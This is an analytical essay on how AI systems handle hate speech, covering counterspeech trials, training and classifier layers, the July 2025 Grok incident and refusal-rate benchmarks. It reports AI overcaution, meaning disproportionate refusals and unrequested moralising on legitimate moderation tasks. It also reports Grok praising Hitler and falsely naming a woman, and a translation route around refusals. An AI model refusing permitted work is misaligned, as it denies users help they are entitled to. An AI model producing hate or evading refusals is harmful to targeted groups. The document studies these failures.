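Unlike a polite refusal, counterspeech is meant to affect what people believe or do. Researchers have mostly studied it on social media, where a reply reaches both the person who posted hate and everyone else reading. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) reviewed that work and concluded that nobody yet had a systematic understanding of which types work best and under what conditions. Several trials of text written by language models have appeared since.

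*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports the most demanding test, conducted on X with 2,664 users who had posted hateful content in June and July 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five groups. Four groups received a reply that either appealed to empathy or warned of the consequences of such posts, and each type of reply was either a generic message written in advance or one that Llama 3 had tailored to the post. The fifth group received no reply. For two weeks the researchers recorded whether users deleted the post, how many more hateful posts they wrote and how toxic their language was. The generic warning significantly reduced hate speech. The tailored messages did not work, and in some respects may have made things worse.

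It isn't clear why the model's warnings failed. In a separate survey, 500 people recognised them as warnings as readily as those written by humans, so difficulty recognising them doesn't explain the failure. *Echoes of Discord* (2025) suggests a possible explanation, which is that people who post hate may experience counterspeech as coercion and hold their beliefs more firmly. A tailored message from a stranger could feel more coercive than a standard notice.

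Other trials had better results with easier goals. For *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) posted 753 automatically generated replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Engagement fell by over 20% on tweets with at least ten views. This may have limited the tweets' spread, but engagement doesn't measure what the people who wrote them thought afterwards.

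*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) compares 36 ways of using Llama 2, an older model, to generate replies to toxic comments in political forums on Reddit. In a preregistered experiment, people rated replies as more adequate and persuasive when the model was given the preceding messages and some of the commenter's past comments. Several more elaborate methods lowered the ratings. The experiment did not measure whether the replies changed the Reddit users' minds.

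When a bot replies to hate speech, bystanders may matter more than the person who posted it. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built Civilbot, a bot that replied using GPT-5, and showed it to 52 young adults in China on a simulated discussion site. Each participant read eight hateful posts with eight styles of reply. They generally found the bot credible and took its replies as a sign that the community rejected hatred, but many thought its reasoning shallow. Reasons and evidence worked relatively well, especially in a friendly tone, and did better than emotional appeals such as denouncing the speaker. Some participants felt encouraged to speak up, some left that to the bot, and some wanted to step in because the bot had done so badly.

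An agent in a private chat differs from all of these bots because the user came to it and can answer back. The best evidence for that setting is *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a preregistered experiment by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, published in November 2025 with support from ADL (2025). The participants were 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. Each described a belief and the evidence for it, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One group then discussed the belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it. A second group talked to the model about working from home, and a third only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

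The debunking conversation lowered confidence by 13.1 points more than the conversation about working from home and by 9.3 points more than the statement. So the statement, which was a bare label, lowered confidence by less than four points more than the working-from-home conversation did. The researchers contacted everyone again after about five weeks, and 896 people responded. By the researchers' main measure, roughly half of the initial change remained. In the debunking group, average confidence fell from about 82 to 67 and then rose to 70, so most participants still leaned towards the theory. The debunking conversation was somewhat less effective for the people with the most antisemitic beliefs.

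Attitudes towards Jews did not improve significantly in the debunking group as a whole. Among the 266 participants who began with an unfavourable view of Jews, they improved by 7.3 points compared with the conversation about working from home. This effect was no longer significant in a simpler comparison at the follow-up, perhaps because the group was so small. The participants were also paid or at least willing to join a study, whereas a man who asks an agent for a leaflet may close the window as soon as it disagrees with him. Disguising the agent as a human probably doesn't help. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, similar conversations reduced belief whether the researchers presented the bot as an AI or as a human.

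A generic warning worked on X, but a generic label did little in the experiment on conspiracy theories. The two trials measured different things, and a warning may give people a reason to keep quiet in public but no reason to change their minds. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) similarly cautions that counterspeech may reduce later hate speech without changing beliefs. An agent in a private chat has no public behaviour to deter, so it should prefer specific facts to warnings. The case for facts is strongest when the user has stated or presupposed a false claim, as in the question about the banks. These trials don't support adding a rebuttal to a translation or a novelist's scene.

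### When an explanation becomes a lecture

Many users complain that agents moralise, and Im and colleagues count this as an error. If a model removes the abuse from a post but adds unrequested moral advice, they class the reply as a partial refusal and include it in their refusal rates. That seems harsh if the advice is one line that the user can delete. It is fairer when an operator's software publishes the output automatically, because the advice then appears in the middle of somebody's post.

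Users in the study by Zheng and colleagues preferred refusals with a reason to refusals without one. Kempt and colleagues defend a duty to object to racist remarks, which rules out staying silent to avoid seeming preachy. Both are reasons to say something, but neither justifies a long reply. Zheng and colleagues did not vary the length of the reasons, so their results cannot show that a paragraph works better than a sentence.

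An explanation usually becomes a lecture when it is about the user's character instead of the text. By saying "I won't write that Muslims are criminals, but I can write about the traffic", the agent tells the user what it will do. A paragraph on the importance of respect implies that the user has none, and a content moderator or a historian will find it insulting. It may also be useless to a bigot, judging by how little effect the bare label had in the conspiracy trial. The facts in the debunking conversations were much longer than the label, but they responded to evidence the participants had offered.

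An agent can give its reason once, briefly, and leave it out when it supplies what the user asked for. If the user disputes the reason or asks for more, the agent can answer with a longer explanation. If the user repeats a false claim about a group, the agent should disagree again, preferably with a new fact. A moderator who has two hundred posts translated in a shift needs none of this, and would be right to complain if every translation ended with a reminder that hatred is harmful.

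## Training and configuring a system to act on the rule

A rule on hate speech has no effect until a developer builds it into a system. OpenAI calls its Model Spec an interface and not an implementation, because it describes the behaviour the company wants but not every detail of how the company produces it. Developers can shape that behaviour during training, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a text. They can also shape it later, through the instructions the model receives and the software around it.

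### Choosing the training data

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection, mostly taken from the web. Before training, a developer can remove hateful pages from the collection with a list of banned words or a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Removing these pages makes the model less likely to continue a sentence in a hateful style.

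Word-list filters cannot distinguish use from mention, so they remove a history of antisemitic caricature along with the caricatures. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that the word list used to filter one popular collection had disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. Accurate filtering also has a drawback. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce such text but also worse at identifying it. A moderator needs an agent that recognises coded insults, which it is unlikely to do if its training data contained none.

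The choice of data also affects how well a system follows the rule in different languages. The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* describes research in which every chatbot tested rejected antisemitism less effectively in Persian than in English. This may be because there is too little Persian training text, and the later stages of training probably also rely heavily on English.

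### Examples and preferences

Next, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good replies. Trainers might write a faithful translation for a moderator and a refusal for a bully who wants taunts. These examples can teach the difference between use and mention if they include close pairs, such as the same slogan requested for a history lesson and for a banner. If nearly every example containing a slur ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse whenever it encounters a slur. More generally, OpenAI says its models depart from the Spec partly because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

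Examples show the model one good reply at a time. In preference training, people compare two replies to the same request, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each reply a score r, and the scores usually relate to the choices by

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If reply A scores two points higher than reply B, for example, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 88%. The developer then trains the agent's model to produce replies with high scores.

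A single score doesn't record why a rater preferred one response to another. A rater who gives a low score to a racist character's speech may dislike the prose, the views or the fact that the agent wrote it at all, but the reward model is trained only on the score. The agent can then learn to produce whatever raters like, such as a cautious tone or agreement with the user, even when the user is bigoted.

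The instructions to the raters also matter. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-3. The new model produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but its output was more toxic than GPT-3's when it was prompted to be toxic. OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and the model had become better at doing what people asked.

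### Written principles and reasoning about a policy

Collecting human comparisons is slow, and a developer that changes its rule may have to collect them again. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced many of these comparisons with written principles. Their model drafted a reply, criticised it against a principle and rewrote it, and they trained the model on the rewritten replies. A model then compared pairs of replies using the principles, and its choices replaced human judgements about harm.

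A principle can state that quoting a slogan to criticise it is acceptable, but the model applying the principle must still identify criticism correctly, and its mistakes pass into the training data. Bai and colleagues also found that too much of this training made replies harsh or filled them with stock reassurances, which can produce an agent that lectures.

Models trained in this way do not necessarily consult the principles when they answer. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, trained OpenAI's reasoning models to do so. They gave a model the relevant policy, had it reason through a request and answer, and kept the answers that a second model judged to follow the policy. They then trained on these answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model had to learn its content. Further training rewarded answers that the second model, which could read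 the policy, rated highly. They reported that the trained models wrongly complied less often and wrongly refused less often.

Deliberative alignment is probably the best of the training methods at separating use from mention, because the model can reason about who is likely to be asking and where the text will go before it writes anything. It also makes the wording of the policy matter more. A model that reasons carefully from OpenAI's hate rule of October 2025, which has no exception for fiction, could refuse a novelist. OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps but isn't a complete solution. OpenAI's training can lag behind revisions to the Spec, can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, and cannot cover every situation users will create.

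### The system prompt

A change to a system prompt takes effect immediately, without retraining. The prompt's author can draw any distinction they can put into words, including the one between use and mention.

But the model may not apply the distinction as its author intended. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told PolitiFact (2025) that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. An instruction meant to change the tone of replies typically changes their content too. An operator that asks for a "fearless" comedian may get contempt for minorities, because the two often occur together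 in the training text.

### Classifiers around the model

Many systems also use separate classifiers to screen the user's message before the model receives it and the model's reply before the user sees it. A typical classifier estimates the probability that a text is hateful, and the system blocks anything above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold blocks more hateful text, such as propaganda leaflets, but also more legitimate text, such as history lessons.

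Distinguishing the use of hate speech from its mention is particularly difficult here because the classifier may receive a passage without the conversation that explains it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that even language models often failed to make this distinction and labelled replies as hateful when they quoted hate speech. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors.

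A developer can train a classifier on labelled posts or give a language model a written policy to apply. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) points out that labelling is slow and can't keep up with what people post. A written policy is easier to update, but its format affects the results. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), accuracy on hate speech was about five points higher with a version laid out for human annotators than with a more structured one, although average accuracy across all categories barely differed. A developer that only reformats its policy could therefore change which posts its model blocks.

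### One scene through every layer

Suppose a novelist uses a writing app to draft a scene in which a councillor tells a village meeting that Roma families must leave, and a schoolteacher interrupts him. According to the system prompt, the app's customers write fiction for adults. The model should write the scene. It was trained on enough history to give the councillor plausible lines, its training examples included bigoted characters, and it reasons correctly that a short speech with a reply from the teacher would be hard to reuse as a leaflet.

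The novelist may still not get her scene. A classifier that screens messages may block her request before it reaches the model because it mentions Roma families and expulsion. If the request gets through, the classifier that screens replies may assess the councillor's speech without her request or the teacher's interruption, and cut the scene off halfway. She will probably blame the model, although it decided correctly. The developer could fix the reply classifier's error by giving it the whole conversation and the system prompt. A different error could occur if the operator adds an instruction that forbids offensive language, perhaps with customer emails in mind.

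A correct refusal is also easy to undo. If the model declines to write a real leaflet against Roma families, an operator's software may treat the refusal as a fault and send the request to a cheaper model that complies. Hostile users can also weaken refusals, which is one reason developers rely on several layers of safeguards.

Extra layers reduce wrongful compliance but increase wrongful refusal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the input classifier wrongly blocks 3% of novelists' legitimate requests, the model wrongly refuses 5% of the rest, and the output classifier wrongly blocks 4% of what remains. About 88% of the requests succeed (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.96), so nearly 12% fail even though no layer wrongly blocks more than 5% of what reaches it. If each layer also misses 20% of real hate leaflets, only 0.8% (0.2³) get past all three, provided that the layers' errors are independent. In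 practice they may not be, because polite wording may get a leaflet past every layer.

### What instructions and fine-tuning changed in "Decoding Hate"

*Decoding Hate* (Piot and Parapar, 2025; first released in 2024) tested how models respond to hateful remarks, and whether instructions or further training improve the responses. Piot and Parapar gave seven models more than 26,000 hateful English sentences without any task or context. About 4,400 came from CONAN, a collection whose sentences often contain no slurs, and about 22,000 from the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset (DGHS), which is cruder. They tested one of the models, Mistral, both with and without its developer's safety prompt. A classifier, MetaHate BERT, then labelled each reply as hateful or not.

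Piot and Parapar had 100 more CONAN sentences rewritten politely, and two people checked that each was still hateful. Human annotators judged the replies to these sentences.

| Model | Hateful replies to CONAN (classifier) | Hateful replies to DGHS (classifier) | Hateful replies to polite versions (annotators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 68.2% | 34.6% | 26% |
| Mistral | 59.3% | 42.6% | 15% |
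| LLaMA 3 | 50.0% | 33.6% | 18% |
| Mistral with safety prompt | 27.5% | 18.2% | 11% |
| Vicuna | 16.7% | 36.5% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.4% | 7.9% | 10% |
| Gemini Pro | 5.0% | 21.4% | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 2.7% | 4% |

The classifier's figures are too high for some models. Annotators read replies to 100 sentences from each collection, chosen from those where the classifier had flagged at least one model's reply. Even in this sample, they judged only 1% of Gemini's replies to DGHS hateful, and none of GPT-4's replies to either collection. But they confirmed the problem with the weaker models, judging 80% of LLaMA 2's replies to CONAN and 56% of its replies to DGHS hateful.

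Piot and Parapar conclude that models give fewer hateful replies when hateful sentences are reworded politely. That may be true of the weaker models, but the comparison is unreliable because annotators judged the replies to the polite versions, while only the classifier judged the replies to the matching originals. The measured rate of hateful replies rose from 3% to 4% for GPT-4 and from 1% to 6% for Gemini, so the better models showed no improvement. Politeness clearly made hate harder for the classifier to detect, since it recognised 75% of the original sentences as hateful but only 17% of the polite ones.

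The researchers then tried to improve LLaMA 2 and Mistral by instructing the model to avoid hate speech, instructing it to answer with counterspeech, or fine-tuning it to give a stock refusal. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier flagged.

| Change | LLaMA 2, CONAN | LLaMA 2, DGHS | Mistral, CONAN | Mistral, DGHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 34.6% | 59.3% | 42.6% |
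| Instruction to use counterspeech | 11.1% | 3.4% | 16.4% | 8.2% |
| Instruction to avoid hate speech | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.9% | 0.6% | 21.0% | 20.1% |

One sentence of instruction thus did as well as fine-tuning for LLaMA 2 and much better for Mistral. The counterspeech instruction was probably more successful than the table suggests. Annotators read 100 of Mistral's replies to DGHS under that instruction and classed them all as counterspeech, but the classifier flagged 18 of them, apparently because it mistook criticism of hatred for hatred. Using this classifier to filter an agent's output would therefore block some of the agent's rebuttals.

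All the inputs were hateful, so a model that refused every message would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often the improved models would refuse a moderator or a novelist. Piot and Parapar doubt that the instruction with the lowest rates suits real use, and prefer counterspeech.

In more recent work, Im and colleagues asked nine models to remove abuse from posts and found that they refused disproportionately often when a post was more toxic or attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. The models refused less in multilingual datasets than in English ones, but the targets that triggered refusals varied by language. A model fine-tuned to give the stock refusal would presumably do very badly on this task. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that models asked to rewrite hate speech may still struggle with subtle or culturally specific expressions.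 It proposes first locating the hateful words, then using an explanation of them to guide the rewriting, in English, Mandarin and Korean.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok answers in public when someone tags it in a post on X, so a mistake in its instructions quickly reaches many readers. On Friday 4 July 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. According to NPR, xAI updated Grok that weekend, instructing it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

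xAI later blamed a different change. According to its statement, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, xAI updated code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, and the update added old instructions that the company had stopped using. These included one for Grok to be "maximally based". The New York Times' *Grok Chatbot Mirrored X Users' 'Extremist Views' in Antisemitic Posts, xAI Says* (2025) explains this as slang for being true to oneself that the far right has adopted for remarks against "woke" views.

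On Tuesday, Grok wrote that a woman in a screenshot was an X user who was celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. NPR found that the account appeared to have nothing to do with her. Grok drew attention to the account's Jewish surname and, when users asked what it meant, replied with antisemitic stereotypes. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Neo-Nazi accounts prompted it to recommend a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape narratives. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. xAI disabled the bot on X at around 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

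xAI apologised late that Friday and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Its engineers had tested the instructions by, among other things, removing parts of them, and identified three passages as the cause. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said that these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. None of the lines mentions Jews or any other group. An instruction to match the tone of a post is harmless in a thread about gardening, but among neo-Nazis it asks the model to write like one.

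xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the system and simulated the threads that had set Grok off. It also added monitoring and checks before release, and promised to publish the new system prompt. It had already removed the weekend's line about politically incorrect claims on Tuesday. That night it also said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, but, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* notes, it didn't specify how.

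According to xAI, the system prompt was the layer that failed, because a software error changed it. But the other layers should have limited the damage. A model with well-trained refusals would not praise Hitler when instructed to match a user's tone. If a classifier checked Grok's output, it either missed the posts or could not block them, and xAI's later promise suggests there may not have been one. The company says it normally runs end-to-end tests before releasing changes, but does not explain how this change got through.

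Several parts of the explanation remain unconfirmed. The old instructions cannot explain anything Grok wrote before xAI restored them, and Grok was already posting antisemitic claims before Monday night. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes a reply from the weekend that blamed Jewish executives for the themes of Hollywood films. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who said that Grok had used one of its antisemitic catchphrases hundreds of times and that this was not new.

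Grok was also probably not just copying its users. Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts", but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came unprompted. Musk's own account is also hard to reconcile with the company's claim that the failure was independent of the model. On 12 July, in a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model. If he was right, the choice of training data was partly at fault.

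The weekend's change to the prompt probably contributed. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests in which xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the prompt did not fully control the model. The most likely explanation is that Monday's update greatly worsened a tendency that the model or the weekend's prompt had already produced, but only xAI has the records that could confirm this.

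Grok 4, the new version, soon had a related problem. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes xAI's explanation of 15 July. When a user asked Grok 4 for its surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week and called itself "MechaHitler" again. xAI changed the prompt once more. The hateful name came from a search result this time, so no selection of training data could have removed it.

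*Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) reports that in March 2026 users found they could get racist posts from Grok by asking for "vulgar" comments. The examples Sky News analysed included profane attacks on Islam and Hinduism. *X probes offensive posts by xAI's Grok chatbot, Sky News reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays Sky's report that X was investigating, which Reuters had not independently confirmed. On Sky's account, users needed only to ask, so removing the three lines in 2025 had not made Grok reliably refuse such requests.

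## Measuring wrongful compliance and wrongful refusal

xAI disabled Grok only after people had read its posts. A test might have caught the fault earlier, and those who did not build a system, such as a school choosing a chatbot for its pupils, have little else to judge it by. An obvious figure to ask for is the refusal rate, the share of requests that an agent declines. On its own it tells a judge very little. An agent that declines 5% of requests may be turning away bullies or historians, and one that declines everything never releases any hate speech.

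### The two error rates

A tester needs to know whether the agent should have refused a request and whether it did. Im and colleagues use t(x) to mark toxic content and g(x) to mark instructions that a model should not follow. For the model's reply y, r(y) = 1 if the model refuses and s(y) = 1 if it moralises. A reply that carries out the request but moralises is a partial refusal.

| | Model refuses, r(y) = 1 | Model complies, r(y) = 0 |
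|---|---|---|
| Model should refuse, g(x) = 1 | Correct refusal | Wrongful compliance |
| Model should comply, g(x) = 0 | Wrongful refusal | Correct compliance, or partial refusal if s(y) = 1 |

The toxicity of the content, t(x), does not appear in the table, because a toxic post can come with a perfectly good instruction. The two error rates are

wrongful compliance rate = P(r(y) = 0 | g(x) = 1)

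wrongful refusal rate = P(r(y) = 1 | g(x) = 0).

The wrongful compliance rate is the share of bad requests that the agent fulfils, and the wrongful refusal rate is the share of good requests that it declines. To calculate either rate, the tester first has to decide g(x) for every request, and people often disagree about that.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent receives 1,000,000 requests that touch on hateful material, and 2% of them seek new hateful text that the agent should withhold. The agent refuses 95% of those requests and 3% of the rest.

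| Invented example | Requests | Refused | Fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking new hateful text | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| All others | 980,000 | 29,400 | 950,600 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 48,400 | 951,600 |

The agent correctly refuses 19,000 requests and wrongly refuses 29,400, so 61% of its refusals are mistakes, even though it refuses only 3% of good requests. Good requests are so much more common than bad ones that this 3% outnumbers all the bad requests it refuses, even though it refuses most of them.

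The overall refusal rate is 4.8%. Another agent could have the same rate by refusing half of the bad requests and 3.9% of the good ones. It would release 10,000 pieces of hate speech instead of 1,000, and someone who saw only the overall refusal rates could not tell the two agents apart.

### What a balanced test set hides

Testers often make about half of their requests bad, because a realistic sample would contain too few bad ones to measure wrongful compliance. Suppose a tester gives the agent in the table 5,000 bad requests and 5,000 good ones. The agent refuses 4,750 of the bad requests and 150 of the good ones, so only about 3% of its refusals are mistakes. Its two error rates are the same as in the table, but the test set contains far fewer good requests for it to refuse.

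A balanced set is still a sensible way to estimate the two error rates. The mistake is to report overall accuracy (96% here), or the share of refusals that were correct, as if users would experience the same thing. A developer can correct for this by applying the measured error rates to the mix of requests that its system actually receives. If b is the share of bad requests, c the wrongful compliance rate and f the wrongful refusal rate, the share of refusals that are mistakes is

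(1 − b)f / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)f].

By the same formula, cutting the wrongful compliance rate from 5% to 1% would reduce hateful releases from 1,000 to 200, but 60% of refusals would still be mistakes. Cutting the wrongful refusal rate from 3% to 1% would lower the share of refusals that are mistakes to 34%, but hateful releases would stay at 1,000. Which improvement is worth more depends on the harm and benefit that set the threshold for refusing.

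Small test sets can also miss rare failures. If a tester sends 300 bad requests and the agent refuses them all, the tester can be about 95% confident only that the true wrongful compliance rate is below 1%. In the example, a 1% rate would still mean 200 releases.

### Refusals to clean up abusive posts

Im and colleagues asked nine models to remove the abuse from posts. They measured only wrongful refusal, because they counted every such request as one a model should meet. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Mixtral, and two versions each of Qwen and Gemma. The researchers used no system prompt, so the refusals came from the models' default behaviour.

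The English posts came from the ParaDetox, Davidson and HateXplain collections. Refusal rates ran from 3.7% for Mixtral to 20.1% for the larger Gemma on ParaDetox, and from 2.7% for the larger Qwen to 16.9% for Mistral on Davidson. HateXplain drew the most refusals, including 19.4% from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 32.5% from Mixtral. Mixtral refused least often on ParaDetox and most often on HateXplain, so it is hard to give a model a single refusal rate even for one task. Im and colleagues suspect that HateXplain drew more refusals because its posts name social groups more often. All of these rates include partial refusals, so some users would have received a usable rewrite along with moral commentary.

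The models' refusals seem to have depended more on a post's meaning than on swearing. Refused posts generally scored higher for toxicity than the average post, but only about 20% of those from HateXplain contained a swear word. A post's length and grammatical complexity made little difference.

To find out which targets drew the most refusals, Im and colleagues calculated a bias ratio for each category c:

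R_c = (share of c among wrongful refusals) / (share of c among all posts).

A ratio above 1 means that posts in the category make up a larger share of the refusals than of all posts. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, so if a tenth of all posts mentioned a nationality, about a sixth of the refused posts would. It was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology, and between 1.16 and 1.30 for sexual orientation, race, culture and socioeconomic class. For disability it was 0.99, and for gender and sex 0.81. Someone trying to tone down a quarrel about immigrants would therefore get less help than someone trying to tone down a quarrel about women. Part of the gap may arise because posts about some groups are more toxic, since the researchers analysed toxicity and target separately.

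When five of the smaller models were tested in other languages, refusal rates were highest in Spanish, at over 40% for one version of Gemma, and lowest in Chinese, where GPT-4o mini's rate was as low as 0.44%. Political ideology was overrepresented among refusals in French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, while German refusals were concentrated on race and ethnicity. The Chinese and Korean posts came from different sources than the French, Spanish and German ones, so the differences may not be due to language alone.

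Because the refusal rate was low in Chinese, Im and colleagues tried translation as a remedy. They translated English posts from HateXplain into Chinese with a separate model, had GPT-4o mini remove the abuse in Chinese, and translated the results back. Refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. The final texts kept a fair amount of the original meaning, though two translations and a rewrite must lose some of it.

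Im and colleagues think models refuse less in Chinese because they are worse at noticing hateful content in it. If so, the method works by making the model less likely to notice hateful content. That does no harm in a tool that only removes abuse. In a general-purpose agent, the method could also help a user who wants hateful text, and the study cannot show how often, because it included no requests that should have been refused. The researchers warn that the method may affect the detection of unsafe content and advise caution in real systems.

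### The ADL AI Index

The campaign group ADL set out to measure something closer to wrongful compliance with its ADL AI Index, which *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) announced in January. Between August and October 2025, ADL's researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models on 37 subtopics, grouped as anti-Jewish bias, anti-Zionist bias and extremism. They used five formats: survey questions, open-ended prompts, multi-step conversations, document summaries and image interpretation. People and AI models assessed the replies. ADL wanted the chats to resemble those of ordinary users rather than people trying to break the safeguards.

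Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. The models did best on classic anti-Jewish claims and worst on extremism. Daniel Kelley of ADL suggested to JNS that AI companies have focused on catastrophic harms, such as chatbots helping someone build a bomb, and neglected the specific features of extremist movements.

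Results depended heavily on the format of the test. On average, the models did best on survey questions and worst on summaries, where some supplied arguments for a hateful theory without indicating that it was false. A tester who used only a questionnaire would have called Grok safe. Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Was the Henry Ford* reports that Grok did very well on the survey questions about Jews and Zionism but scored zero on five of the Index's 15 tests.

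Meta complained about an earlier ADL study, saying that people ask AI tools open-ended questions and do not pick answers from a list, the website Madan reports. The complaint was reasonable, but Grok's results suggest that more realistic questions can make a model look worse.

ADL did not give full credit for a bare refusal because the Index measures whether a model can detect and counter a hateful claim as well as avoid repeating it. When researchers supplied an article denying the Holocaust and asked for talking points, a model scored higher if it declined and explained why. Kelley told JNS that models should also push back against the ideas. A user who half believes the article learns nothing from a bare refusal. The tester also gets less evidence, because a model may send the same one-line reply whether it recognised a false claim or reacted to the word "Holocaust".

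Because a reply could lose marks for being too timid, Grok's score of 21 does not mean that 79% of its replies were hateful. The scores also do not include a rate of wrongful refusal. A model trained to do well on the Index might add a rebuttal even to a plain summary for an archivist's catalogue.

ADL has run into the opposite problem elsewhere. For ADL's *The Safety Divide*, its researchers put ten prompts, ten times each, to 17 open-source models, which anyone can download and run. They gave each model a "guardrail score", in which W_R and W_E are the weights on refusal and evasion:

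W_R × refusal rate + (1 − W_R − W_E) × (1 − harmful rate) + W_E × (1 − evasion rate).

"Evasion" here means supplying harmful material behind a disclaimer, such as a claim that it is hypothetical. A model that refuses everything has a refusal rate of 1 and harm and evasion rates of 0, so it scores 1 whatever the weights are. gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, scored 0.99. ADL noticed that it had refused nearly every prompt, left it out of most of the results, and acknowledged that such a score does not fully reflect safety.

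The same report gave GPT-5 a score of 0.75, against 0.94 for the older GPT-4o. ADL says OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give partial or general answers where GPT-4o would have refused, and that GPT-5's replies may not have been worse. The grading method supports that possibility, because software counted a reply as harmful if it contained certain keywords, which for hate speech included "racist" and "sexist". A reply explaining why a claim is racist could therefore count against the model. ADL says people reviewed some replies, but others may still be mislabeled.

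### ADL's interest and its definition of antisemitism

ADL campaigns against antisemitism and uses grades to pressure institutions. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *ADL alleges 'systemic' anti-Jewish bias in cultural spaces* (2026) reports that ADL began giving universities letter grades for their handling of antisemitism in 2024. Many people in higher education criticised the grades, as did Hillel International, a Jewish student organisation, but several universities changed their policies. ADL then created a unit for ratings and assessments, which also worked on the AI Index. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and campaigners often know the material better than anyone else. A general safety tester might well miss a coded phrase that ADL's staff would recognise. But ADL wants companies to change, and it chose the questions, the definition and the marking scheme, so it would help if a group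 with different commitments repeated the test.

The most disputed part is the definition of antisemitism, in which ADL includes bias against Zionists and Zionism. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's 2016 working definition offers some support, because its examples of antisemitism include denying the Jewish people their right to self-determination. The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism, which a group of scholars published in 2021, holds that opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism is not antisemitic in itself. Defenders of the broader definition reply that speakers often say "Zionists" when they mean Jews, and that a rule that ignores this is easy to evade.

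Some of ADL's material would count as antisemitic by almost any definition. In one test, researchers showed the models a magazine cover blaming Zionists for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and asked for talking points. The cover repeats an old conspiracy theory about Jews, with "Zionists" in place of "Jews". An argument that Israelis and Palestinians should share a single state is less clearly antisemitic. The United Nations excludes communication about states from its definition of hate speech, and a model that discusses the argument on its merits may be following its developer's rules.

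The models' worse results on anti-Zionist claims may mean that they miss hatred expressed in political vocabulary, or that they treat a contested question as contested. A reader who rejects ADL's definition can still use the anti-Jewish results, because ADL assessed the categories separately.

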